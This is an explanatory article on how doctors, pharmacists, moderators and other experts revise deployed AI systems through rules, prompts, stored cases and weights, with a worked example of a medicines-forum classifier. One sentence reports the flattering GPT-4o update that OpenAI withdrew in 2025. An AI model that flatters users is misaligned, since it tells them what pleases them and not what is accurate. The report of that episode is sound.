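# How Domain Experts Can Keep Revising a Deployed AI Model's Behavior

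## What can be changed in a deployed model, and by whom

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people already use for real work, such as sorting forum posts, drafting replies to patients or checking invoices. Developers test the model before release, but people discover many of its mistakes only when they use it. Doctors, lawyers, moderators and other domain experts, who know the model's subject but are not machine-learning engineers, are often best placed to recognize these mistakes. Most of them cannot retrain a model, but they can still change what it does because it is part of a larger system, and changing several parts of that system requires no experience training neural networks.

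### The parts of a deployed system

Today's AI models are neural networks, made of many simple, connected processing units. The strengths of the connections are the model's weights, which the US telecommunications agency NTIA defines in its *Glossary* as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training by adjusting them when the model gets an example wrong.

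The first and longest round of training produces a base model with general abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this round takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An organization that wants a customer-service chatbot or a moderation tool therefore usually builds on another company's base model. It may fine-tune that model, which means changing its weights by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Some suppliers let customers download the weights. Others offer access only through an online connection, so even the customer's engineers can change the weights only as far as the supplier allows.

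Other parts of the system can be changed without changing the weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every input. In retrieval, search software finds relevant documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of adapting a trained model and puts prompts and retrieval in the same class because both work through the input text. It excludes filters and output rules because they constrain the output without changing the model or its input text. These rules may still be the easiest thing for an expert with a complaint to change.

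Many deployed models are classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "remove" or "leave up". A classifier can be a small network trained only for that task, or a general language model instructed to answer with a label.

### A worked example: leftover medicines

Suppose a forum uses a classifier to remove posts that offer prescription medicines. Local pharmacies start taking back unused medicines, and members ask where to return leftover tablets. The classifier removes many of these questions too. A pharmacist who advises the forum notices this and wants the questions allowed unless the poster offers to pass the medicines on to someone else.

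Suppose members write 1,000 posts about medicines in a week, of which 100 offer prescription medicines and 900 do not. The model removes 120 posts, including 90 of the offers and 30 harmless posts. Of the harmless posts removed, 20 are questions about leftover medicines. Google's course material on classification defines three measures that describe this result.

- Precision is the share of removed posts that really were offers: 90 out of 120, or 75%.
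- Recall is the share of all offers that the model removed: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model removed: 30 out of 900, or 3.3%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all posts that the model judged correctly, is 96%, but this is of little use to the pharmacist. Offers are so rare that a model that removed nothing would still score 90%.

Suppose an engineer responds to the complaint by exempting every post that contains the word "leftover". The 20 questions now stay up, but so do 15 offers such as "leftover painkillers, message me". The model removes 85 posts, 75 of them offers. Precision rises to 88% and the false-positive rate falls to 1.1%, but recall falls from 90% to 75%. The 15 missed offers are a regression, meaning behavior that was right before the change and is wrong after it. A pharmacist who checked only the wrongly removed posts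 would miss the regression and call the change a success.

### Correcting an answer and revising behavior

A revision is a lasting change to the system, meant to alter how it handles future cases. A moderator who restores the post that the pharmacist complained about corrects only that output, and the system will still remove the next question about leftover tablets.

The same gap exists in chat systems. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) compares having experts edit a model's draft directly with having them ask for changes in a further message. Direct edits carried over more reliably into later turns and tired the experts less, including in a user study with researchers refining scientific summaries. This helps with the document at hand, but a colleague who opens a new conversation would still get the original mistake. For this reason, Afdideh and colleagues treat persistence as a separate property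 of any adaptation. An instruction typed into one session disappears when the session ends, while the same instruction in a maintained system prompt applies to everyone until someone removes it.

A revision also has to apply to the right other cases, and expert feedback varies in how much it helps with that. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes feedback on particular cases from feedback about the domain in general. A radiologist can mark what a given X-ray shows or explain which region of such images matters. Likewise, the pharmacist can label one post "should have stayed up" or state the principle about returns and handovers.

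Neither has changed the system yet. Chen and colleagues illustrate the remaining step with a public official who wants a model to favor funding a project more strongly the more people it serves. An engineer can add or remove training examples, penalize violations during training, or allow only models that satisfy the condition. The official has no obvious way to tell which method the engineer chose. Chen and colleagues were writing about models that learn from labeled examples, where most such requests end in retraining. With a language model, an operator can put the pharmacist's principle into the instructions almost word for word, which leaves less to translate but doesn't guarantee that the model will apply the words as the pharmacist meant them.

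### The revision cycle

A complete revision begins when an expert notices an error and states the correction. Someone then turns the correction into a change to some part of the system, tests the change on cases besides the one that prompted it, releases it, and records who changed what and why. The process repeats when an expert notices another error.

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) documents much of such a cycle at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, where an AI assistant answers questions from users of the laboratory's supercomputers. Jiang and colleagues found that a bad answer does not reveal what needs repair. The facility's documents may lack the information, the search may have missed it, the system's instructions may be at fault, the model may have erred despite good material, or an external tool may have failed. A different team is responsible for fixing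 each cause. The researchers therefore built a diagnostic program, part fixed rules and part language model, that assigns each failure to one of these five causes, and then used experts to improve the program.

Three domain scientists labeled 150 of the assistant's responses with the correct diagnosis and wrote down their reasons; a fourth settled disagreements. The reasons mattered because they suggest which rule or instruction to change, while a corrected label shows only that the program was wrong. For each proposed change, a reviewer named in advance the cases that should improve and those that should stay the same. The team tried twelve changes and accepted three. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 cases, but only from 35 to 40 of the 52 cases kept out of the design work.

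The nine rejections are perhaps the more useful result, because three quarters of the proposals failed the test even though people who knew the system well had thought them through. The last steps of the cycle are also missing for the assistant itself. When Jiang and colleagues wrote, no correction to its documents had been approved and added to the live service.

### The engineer in the middle

In most organizations, an engineer has to turn an expert's correction into a change to the model, and this is where revisions get stuck. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes machine-learning practitioners who were grouping proteins for a team of biochemists. The practitioners would produce a grouping and call a meeting, where the biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The practitioners would then adjust the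 settings, recompute everything and call another meeting. They became frustrated enough to write new algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting. The paper argues more generally for updates that are immediate, small and confined to one aspect of the model, because people without technical training can then steer it by trial and error.

Language models take instructions in ordinary language, but so far this has only partly removed the need for an intermediary. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of methods for instructing language models, ends a worked exercise by advising that a prompt engineer, who knows how to get a behavior from a model, work with domain experts, who know which behavior is wanted and why.

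*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week study of teaching experts working with three developers at an American university to build a chatbot that advises teachers. The experts attended workshops to improve the criteria by which a second language model would grade the chatbot's answers. They spotted grades they disagreed with, but they could not change a criterion and immediately see how the grades changed, and they made only minor edits to the wording. When the experts later found it tedious to rate whole conversations, the developers took over much of the rating. The study covered one small team whose chatbot was still in development, but the problem looks general, because experts who cannot see the effect of a change have little reason to attempt a large one.

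Shared tools help with some of this. *LLARS* (Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor in which counselors and developers write prompts together, try them on a model immediately and return to earlier versions. The six experts and three developers interviewed preferred it to passing documents back and forth, but nine interviews by the tool's own makers cannot show that the resulting prompts were better. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calls the route through an engineer slow and lossy, and proposes that experts approve correction rules directly.

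### Four places to make a change

Whether an expert needs the engineer depends largely on where the change goes. There are four main places.

| Place | Who can edit it | When it takes effect | How far it generalizes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer: if-then rules that ordinary software applies to inputs or outputs | An expert with a suitable editor, otherwise an engineer | At once | Only to cases that meet the stated conditions | Switch the rule off |
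| Policy text: written instructions that the model reads at each decision | Anyone with access who can write precisely | At the next decision | As far as the model's reading of the words extends | Restore the old wording |
| Stored cases or corrections that the system looks up | An expert who can label or comment on cases | Once the entry is searchable | To cases that the search finds similar | Delete the entry |
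| Weights | Engineers with training data and the right to train the model | After training, testing and a new release | Widely, sometimes to unrelated cases | Return to the old weights, losing every other lesson from that training |

The pharmacist's wish could be implemented in any of these places. A rule might exempt posts that contain both "leftover" and "return" and no phrase from a list of offers. The policy text would need one more sentence. A case library, which stores past cases with their approved decisions, would hold a dozen real posts that the pharmacist has decided, including some in which a question turns into an offer halfway through. To change the weights, the forum would need a larger set of labeled posts and a training run.

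Weights are the hardest place to make one small correction. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), the researcher Eric Mitchell gave the example of teaching a model that Rishi Sunak had just become British prime minister. If training adjusts the weights too little, the model gives the new name only in response to one particular wording, but if it adjusts them too much, the model may also name Sunak as prime minister of India. Mitchell compared storing corrections outside the weights to keeping a notebook in a student's back pocket, where 10,000 entries stay separate instead of blurring together as they can inside the weights. However, a stored correction helps only if the system finds it at the right moment.

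The four places also interact. If an old keyword rule deletes posts before they reach the model, the pharmacist's changes to the policy text will have no effect on those posts. The first step, as at Argonne, is to find the part that caused the error.

### Why behavior needs revising

Some errors are present from the first day but are only discovered later. A system that worked well can also need revision for three reasons, and the reason determines which part of the earlier work is still usable.

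The take-back scheme brought the forum new kinds of cases, with questions its model had rarely handled, while the right treatment of offers stayed the same. The forum's earlier decisions remain valid, but it has to add new ones. Afdideh and colleagues note that software can often detect this kind of shift without labeled examples, because the incoming material looks different.

The policy may change instead. If the forum decides to ban requests for prescription medicines as well as offers, posts that were rightly left up last month become violations. Monitoring the posts will not reveal this, because the posts themselves look the same as before. Someone who knows the new policy has to relabel old cases, including those in the golden set, the fixed collection of expert-labeled cases that the forum uses to test every version. Stored corrections that were right under the old policy now lead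 the model to wrong decisions.

The third reason is a change of base model, which domain experts have the least say over. When the supplier withdraws a version or the operator moves to a cheaper one, the behavior may shift even though the posts, the policy and the correct labels stay the same. *The Prompt Report* describes prompts as quite sensitive to the specific model used and to details of wording that have no obvious reason to matter. The pharmacist's sentence about leftover medicines was tuned until the old model applied it properly, and it may work differently in the new one.

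## How experts notice and state a correction

Experts can correct only the errors they hear about or look for, and they don't read most of what a deployed model produces. How an organization collects complaints, ratings and reviews therefore largely determines which errors it corrects and how much it learns about what the model should have done instead.

### Where corrections come from

On the medicines forum, the first sign of trouble would probably be an appeal, a member's request to restore a removed post. Appeals take the forum little effort, because members find the errors themselves and often supply the missing context. But they reveal only posts that the model was wrong to remove. Some of the 30 members whose harmless posts it removed will appeal, but nobody will report their own offer of painkillers that the model missed. If the forum revised its model using only appeals, the model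 would probably grow steadily more lenient.

Ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, are more numerous but less informative. A thumbs-down may mean the answer was false or merely unwelcome. A patient who receives a confident but mistaken answer has no reason to mark it down. Ratings also favor answers that users enjoy, which contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

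In some professions, an expert sees the output before anyone acts on it. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). When a doctor edits a drafted reply, the system gets a wrong version and a right one without any extra work from the doctor. But the edit seldom shows whether the doctor changed a sentence because the dose was wrong, because it sounded cold, or for some other reason. An unedited draft is even weaker evidence, since a busy doctor may approve it without reading closely. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that clinicians must watch for errors with limited insight into how the model reached its conclusion.

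Finding unreported errors requires reading outputs that nobody complained about. In the forum's example week, the model left up 880 posts, 10 of which were offers. If the pharmacist read 100 of those posts at random, they would expect to find about one offer and would have a 30% chance of finding none. Of these methods, only random review can show how common an error is, but it's a slow way to collect examples of a rare one.

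Experts who label a model's output can record more than whether it is right or wrong. In *Make your LLM app a Domain Expert* (Lovejoy, 2025), a doctor describes the review screen at his company, Anterior, whose software helps US health insurers decide whether to approve treatments. A clinician sees the patient's record beside the model's reasoning and marks the decision correct or incorrect. If it is incorrect, the clinician also records whether the model misread the record, reasoned badly about the medicine or misapplied the insurer's rules. The clinician can also click a button on the same screen to propose the knowledge the model lacked.

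A clinician may need to tell the model how an insurer interprets its own rules, as one of Lovejoy's cases shows. Before approving knee surgery, the model had to establish whether the patient had tried conservative therapy for at least six weeks without success. If a note says that physiotherapy began eight weeks ago and the record never mentions it again, whether that is enough depends on the insurer's interpretation. Anterior counts which types of failure lead to the most wrongful approvals and works on those first. The company reports that its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high) rose from 95.7% to 99.2% in eight weeks with one customer, but Lovejoy gives no sample size.

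### Choosing which cases an expert sees

Experts have little time, so organizations look for software to pick out the cases they should review. A second language model can check every output and send the doubtful ones to experts, but it may miss many of the errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 models as judges of model-written feedback on 366 faulty computer programs. Most judges recognized more than 96% of the correct feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the faulty feedback.

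Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and the judge performs at those rates. The judge would send the expert 25 of the errors and 36 good outputs, and would approve the other 75 errors. Models have improved since, but an organization can find out how well its own judge works only if experts also read some of the outputs the judge approved.

Another approach, active learning, picks the cases from which the system would learn the most, often those where the model is least certain. *Keeping Experts in the Loop* (2024) describes a system for classifying clinical notes that is designed to avoid showing its expert redundant examples. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) extends active learning to agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. A failed attempt of 17 steps may contain only one or two decisions that mattered, so an expert who reads all of it wastes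 most of their effort.

SynAct has the agent attempt the same task eight times. The software then finds points where several attempts reached the same situation but took different actions, and measures whether the choice affected the final result. Its score is the mutual information between the action A and the outcome O:

I(A;O) = H(O) − H(O|A)

H(O) is the entropy of the outcome, which measures in bits how unpredictable the outcome is. H(O|A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known. Suppose an agent looks up a customer by name in four attempts and by order number in four others. If all eight end in the same answer, the score is 0, and there is little sign that advice on this choice would help. If every search by name ends in one answer and every search by number ends in another, the score is 1 bit. A measure of how much the actions vary would give 1 bit in both cases.

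The score requires no answer key, and it is useful even when all eight attempts fail, as long as they fail in different ways. The software sends the highest-scoring decisions to the expert together. The expert then writes a short rule about what to do and a description of the mistake it prevents.

Liu and colleagues tried this with four models on four sets of tasks, and accuracy rose in all 16 combinations, by an average of 11.7 percentage points at the best round. But the "expert" was another AI model, Claude Opus, so the experiment doesn't show what a human specialist would write or how long they would take. Ranking the decisions also helped less than the theory implies. In the final version of the experiment, one round of rule-writing gained about as much when the software picked decisions at random as when it ranked them. Ranking was more useful when the expert remained available while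 the agent worked. In that setting, SynAct or a variant beat the other ways of choosing tasks for the expert in 15 of the 16 combinations.

SynAct can also miss an error that the agent makes every time. The forum's model might remove the same question about leftover tablets in all eight attempts, with high confidence. With no disagreement between attempts and little uncertainty, SynAct would not send the question to the pharmacist, so the forum would still need appeals and random samples.

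In *Policy Maps*, Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2024) instead let experts survey the whole collection of cases. Their tool, Policy Projector, draws a map on which similar cases lie close together and suggests names for groups that the existing policy does not cover. Twelve AI safety specialists at Apple each spent part of an hour-long session using it on 400 emails and text messages that a model had summarized.

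The participants first looked for gaps in the policy using only a written list of harms. Eight drew on incidents they remembered from work, and four found no gaps. All twelve then found gaps with the map, but because the list always came first, some of that improvement may reflect more time spent thinking. They wrote 24 if-then policies and defined 31 concepts of their own, almost all different. One participant realized that blocking summaries of violent messages could hide a threat from its target, and wrote a rule to warn the reader instead. The tool's automatic classifier was 85.8% accurate at matching cases to concepts, so the map would still show experts some cases in the wrong place.

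### Labels, rules or prompts

Once experts have noticed an error, they have to state the correction in a form the system can use. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) compared three forms in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*. They recruited 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates at two US universities, and asked them to imagine that their YouTube videos on gun control had gone viral. Each participant first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove" according to their own taste. The researchers scored each person's filters against that person's marks.

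Each participant then built a filter in three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each.

- With labels, they marked further comments, and a small classifier learned from the marks. The software chose the comments about which the classifier was least certain.
- With rules, they listed phrases that a comment must or must not contain. The design drew on Reddit's AutoModerator, and the software suggested similar phrases and caught variant spellings.
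- With prompts, they described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they wished, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 applied the description.

Wang and colleagues saved each filter every 30 seconds and tested it against its maker's answer key. The table gives the average differences after 15 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
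|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Prompts minus rules | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompting thus caught 20 to 23 more of every 100 comments that a participant wanted removed. Participants wanted to remove about 35 of their 100 test comments on average, so the prompted filters caught seven or eight more per participant. But since accuracy stayed the same, the filters must also have removed about as many extra comments that the participant wanted to keep. Some participants would have accepted that tradeoff, while others worried more about losing harmless comments.

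Prompting was also quick. The prompted filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average, and 95% of their best recall within seven. By the end, people who wrote prompts had looked at 53 comments, compared with 133 for people who labeled examples and 127 for people who wrote rules.

Progress then slowed. Precision stopped improving under all three methods, although with labels it first rose from a very low level. Participants found it easier to add another category of unwanted comment than to narrow one they had already written, and adding categories does not improve precision. They also struggled to convey differences of degree, such as between a mild insult and a serious attack. One participant's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and the participant could not work out why. Others pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the model still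 let it through. Many ended up writing prompts that resembled rules, with lists of forbidden words, or that consisted mostly of examples.

Participants had no clear favorite when asked which method they would use in real life. Labels suited people who could recognize an unwanted comment but could not say what made it unwanted. Prompts suited clear, general preferences, such as removing all calls for violence. Rules suited a specific topic or event, such as news of a particular bombing, where a short list of words was enough.

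The findings about which method suits which preference probably apply to experts better than the numbers do. The pharmacist's principle about returns and handovers is clear and general, so a prompt is the natural place to start, while a newly banned product name needs a rule. But the participants were lay people expressing their own tastes, which nobody could contradict. An expert has to apply a standard shared with colleagues, and usually repairs an existing system instead of building a new one. Fifteen minutes is also too short to show whether precision would eventually start improving again if someone revised a prompt every week.

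### Trying out a policy while writing it

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo et al., 2025) describes 19 workshops that OpenAI and outside researchers held over 15 weeks in 2024, in which nine mental-health experts wrote policies for how a chatbot should respond to people in distress. The experts proposed sensible rules, but they had no model that followed those rules and so could not see their effects. One expert pointed out that a good rule might have unforeseen consequences. The experts also lost time polishing the wording. Discussion improved when they had sample conversations to look at, because a recurring mistake was an obvious candidate for a rule.

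Feng and colleagues built PolicyPad in response. Experts write a policy together in a shared document, and each has a private panel where a model answers sample conversations under the current draft. When an expert rewrites one of the model's answers, the software proposes a policy statement that would lead to similar answers. This helps experts who can recognize a good answer but struggle to state the principle behind it.

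In the evaluation of PolicyPad, 22 experts in mental health and law worked in eight small groups. Each group spent 25 minutes writing with PolicyPad and 25 with a simpler tool that had the same editor and model but no built-in sample conversations or checklist of goals. Of the statements they wrote with PolicyPad, 40 (51.9%) had no counterpart in the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic or in earlier workshops with lawyers, compared with 10 (18.2%) for the simpler tool. One group of lawyers decided that the model should answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer.

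New statements are not necessarily better. When the groups rated each other's policies, they found those from the two tools equally important and agreed with them equally. The experts also accepted every statement the software proposed, including some they considered imperfect. The proposals may have been useful starting points, or the experts may have stopped checking them closely.

### Letting experts publish changes themselves

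At Portola, which makes an AI companion app called Tolan, the experts, who include a behavioral researcher and a science fiction writer, can also put the prompts they write into the live product without an engineer. This is Portola's own account, published in *How Portola empowers subject matter experts to improve AI quality*, a customer story by Braintrust, which sells Portola its testing software. The behavioral researcher, Lily Doyle, spends about an hour a day reading chat logs. When she sees a recurring fault, such as too much slang or too many questions like "waffles or pancakes?", she collects between 10 and 200 real examples. She then compares answers from the current prompt and a revised one side by side and judges them herself.

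Portola reports making four times as many prompt changes per week as it did when each one required a ticket and an engineer's review, but it gives no comparable measure of whether conversations improved. Doyle sees no use in a permanent golden set because the model and the prompt change so often. Her collections work well for checking whether a known fault has gone away, but less well for catching regressions.

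### Why criteria shift

Having one expert judge the results doesn't guarantee a consistent standard, because the expert's criteria often change during grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, when they watched nine people who build products with language models grade a model's attempts to extract the names of people, organizations and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade but discovered many of them only by grading, which the researchers called criteria drift.

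The drift took two forms, and five of the nine participants showed both. They added criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they had not imagined, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. One of them admitted to marking outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

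Adding a criterion usually means that someone has put into words something they already knew. Relaxing one is harder to interpret, because the grader may have realized that the first version was too strict or may have grown used to the model's mistakes. Either way, early corrections can contradict later ones from the same person. If the pharmacist labels 200 posts over a month, having them recheck the first 50 is worthwhile before anyone bases a revision on the labels. One of Shankar's participants suggested that the tool should make everyone read at least 20 outputs before choosing criteria.

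The participants were software practitioners working on an unfamiliar task, so specialists with years of practice might drift less. But specialists also have settled views, which can conflict.

### Why experts disagree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists independently rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same scoring guide. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters. Across the eight qualities rated, the correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the lowest acceptable value.

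The psychiatrists agreed least on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake matters most, and agreed best on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Their differences were systematic, with some consistently scoring higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their scores. One put immediate safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to the person's culture.

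Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each outlook is, but enough to show that averaging their ratings can mislead. Suppose one rates a reply 5 because it keeps a distressed person talking, and another rates it 1 because it delays mention of a crisis line. The average of 3 represents neither view, and adding more raters would make it more stable but no more meaningful. A model trained on such averages may learn a compromise that both psychiatrists would reject.

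More specific questions may reduce the problem. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) presents criteria, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, for replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Human raters who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement. But the raters were not domain experts, and they may have agreed partly because they had no clinical views of their own that could conflict with the criteria.

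Meetings can hide disagreement among experts. The experts in the PolicyPad evaluation rarely challenged one another directly, perhaps out of politeness towards new colleagues, even though the groups reached different conclusions about whether a model should ever act like a therapist. The psychiatrists' differences were visible because each scored the responses alone. An organization that wants to know whether its experts agree should therefore collect their judgments separately before any discussion.

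If the experts turn out to hold different principles, someone with authority has to choose between them or decide where each applies. A deciding vote, like the fourth scientist's at Argonne, gives the engineers a single label, but unless someone also keeps the original judgments, the next person to revise the system will not know that the experts disagreed.

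## Rules that experts write and edit

Experts can write many corrections as if-then rules, such as "if a post asks where to return medicines, leave it up". Ordinary software applies such a rule the same way every time, and an expert who finds a mistake can read the rule and see which condition caused it. In the 1980s, companies built AI systems called expert systems out of hand-written rules. They could easily add a rule but had difficulty changing a large collection of them.

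### Why large rule bases became hard to change

XCON, one of the best-known expert systems, checked orders for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could choose from so many components that some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. XCON completed each order and worked out where each component should go in the cabinet. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* is an insider's account of what happened after Carnegie Mellon University delivered the first version, with about 750 rules, in 1980. DEC's maintenance team did not know the programming language XCON was written in, and most of them had no background in AI. They needed about a year and much help from the university to take over. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for such work.

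By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen each working day. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. DEC was by then writing a successor in a new rule language meant to make maintenance easier.

A developer can add a rule without editing the others, but what it does depends on which other rules apply to the same case. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* points out that programs containing rules suffered from the same maintenance problems as any other software. Suppose the forum has one rule that removes posts offering medicines and another that leaves up posts about pharmacies. Before adding a third rule, for posts that offer to meet outside a pharmacy, someone has to know that the other two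 exist and which takes priority. If there are only ten rules, they can read them all. XCON's 6,200 rules formed about 19 million pairs, and although most pairs probably never applied to the same order, no one could check them by reading. Maintenance became a job for trained engineers, and experts had to go through them to change the system.

### Attaching exceptions to the rule that erred

Ripple-down rules are organized so that an expert can keep adding rules without reading the existing ones. The method grew out of work at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, where researchers maintained an expert system that added clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, traces it to the researchers' observation that experts, when asked about a case, pointed to features that justified their conclusion rather than explaining how they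 had reached it. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* likewise observes that experts are usually good at judging cases but not at stating their knowledge abstractly. The method therefore requires experts only to judge particular cases.

The expert reads the system's conclusion about a case as part of their normal work. If the conclusion is wrong, they revise the system as follows.

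1. The expert gives the right conclusion.
2. The software finds the rule that produced the wrong one. Beside the new case, it displays the case that originally prompted that rule, called the rule's cornerstone case.
3. The expert selects one or more features that distinguish the new case from the cornerstone case.
4. The software makes those features the conditions of a new rule and attaches it to the rule that erred. From then on, it consults the new rule only when a case has already met the conditions of the old one.
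5. The software checks whether the new rule would also apply to other stored cornerstone cases. If it would, the expert either adds a condition that tells the cases apart or accepts that the earlier conclusion should change too.
6. The software stores the new case as the new rule's own cornerstone case.

In the pure form of the method, experts add exceptions instead of editing or deleting rules. Each exception overrides the old rule in one context and leaves it in force everywhere else.

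Suppose the forum used this method instead of a model, starting from a default rule that leaves every post up. A member writes, "Leftover painkillers, message me." To remove this post, the pharmacist adds rule 1, which removes any post that contains both "leftover" and a word from a list of medicines. After the take-back scheme begins, a member asks, "Where can I return leftover tablets? Message me if you know." Rule 1 removes this harmless question. The software shows the pharmacist the two posts together. Both contain "leftover" and "message me", but only the question contains "return", so the pharmacist adds rule 2, an exception to rule 1 that leaves up posts containing "return".

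Later someone writes "The pharmacy won't let me return these leftover tablets. Message me if you want them." Rule 1 applies, then rule 2, and the post stays up, so the pharmacist needs an exception to the exception. They first choose "message me" as its condition. The software finds that the new rule would also remove the harmless question, which contains the same words. The pharmacist could accept this, but instead adds "want them" to the condition, because those words appear only in the offer.

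| Rule | Exception to | Condition | Decision | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Leave up | None |
| 1 | Rule 0 | Contains "leftover" and a word for a medicine | Remove | "Leftover painkillers, message me." |
| 2 | Rule 1 | Contains "return" | Leave up | "Where can I return leftover tablets? Message me if you know." |
| 3 | Rule 2 | Contains "message me" and "want them" | Remove | "The pharmacy won't let me return these leftover tablets. Message me if you want them." |

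Rule 3 doesn't affect a member who writes "Message me if you want them" about concert tickets, because the software reaches rule 3 only through rules 1 and 2. Ordinary software follows this nesting exactly, but a language model given the same policy in prose may apply the wrong exception.

The check protects only the stored cases, though. Suppose another member writes, "I return home on Friday with leftover sleeping pills. Who needs some?" Rule 1 alone would have removed this offer, but rule 2 lets it through because it contains "return". The check could not catch this regression because no cornerstone case resembled the post. The forum has to find the post in some other way before the pharmacist can add another exception.

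The rules in this example give each post a single decision. Pathology reports often need several comments, so a later version of the method follows every branch whose conditions hold and reports all the conclusions it reaches. With this version, a forum could remove a post and also send its author a list of take-back pharmacies. However, two branches may reach the same wrong conclusion, and the expert then has to correct both. Richards reports that experts usually arrive at a precise enough rule after two or three cases, and that commercial versions can copy a correction to the other branches automatically. An expert who regrets a rule can attach a stopping rule, which cancels its conclusion without replacing it.

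### Results from pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use, PEIRS, commented on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. It went live with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000, according to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method. A registrar, a doctor training in the specialty, wrote the rules. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, of which about 100 received comments, and a pathologist checked the comments PEIRS wrote. PEIRS ran for about four years, until the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases or receive its comments.

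*Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) gives more detailed figures from a later commercial version. At one laboratory, pathologists added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while the system interpreted about 6 million cases, or roughly one new rule for every 400 cases. Each rule took 77 seconds on average, about 350 hours in total, and pathologists edited under 1.5% of the reports. According to Richards, the time needed to add a rule did not depend on how many rules already existed, even when there were thousands. XCON's engineers, in contrast, found that the number of existing rules did affect how long it took to add one.

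These figures come from people with an interest in the product. Members of the group behind PEIRS founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the software, and Compton owns a small stake in it. The counts of rules and cases are probably reliable because the software records them automatically. The editing rate is weaker evidence, as with doctors' unedited drafts.

Compton and colleagues also describe two laboratories in the same specialty that ended up with about 1,000 and 9,300 rules. The size of a rule base is therefore a poor guide to how difficult its subject is. One laboratory may have wanted more detailed comments. The number of rules also depends on the order in which cases arrive and on how specific the expert's first conditions are, as Richards shows with a small example about classifying animals.

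More recent figures in *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* come largely from the company. Over 90 sites use its software, and pathologists have written more than 800 sets of rules themselves after a few days' training. One set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Adding rules to it took about 28 hours in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. Across the company's customers, over 80% of patient-specific reports now go out without a human check.

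A system that works without supervision needs a way to recognize unfamiliar cases. Compton, Preston and colleagues studied a simple warning for this in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. The software records the values from earlier cases that followed the same path through the rules, and alerts the expert when a new case contains a value outside their range.

Laboratory data suit both the rules and the warning because a result is already a table of named measurements, often with earlier results from the same patient. PEIRS had built-in functions such as the average or the net change, so a pathologist could refer to a rising hormone level without defining "rising" by the words in a text. A forum post has no named measurements, so the pharmacist had to rely on the words "return" and "want them".

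### Correcting a language model's output

Experts can write rules that act on a language model's output. Simple word rules, like those that Reddit's AutoModerator applies to posts, can also screen the input before the model processes it. The output is often easier to test than the input, especially if the model has to fill in named fields.

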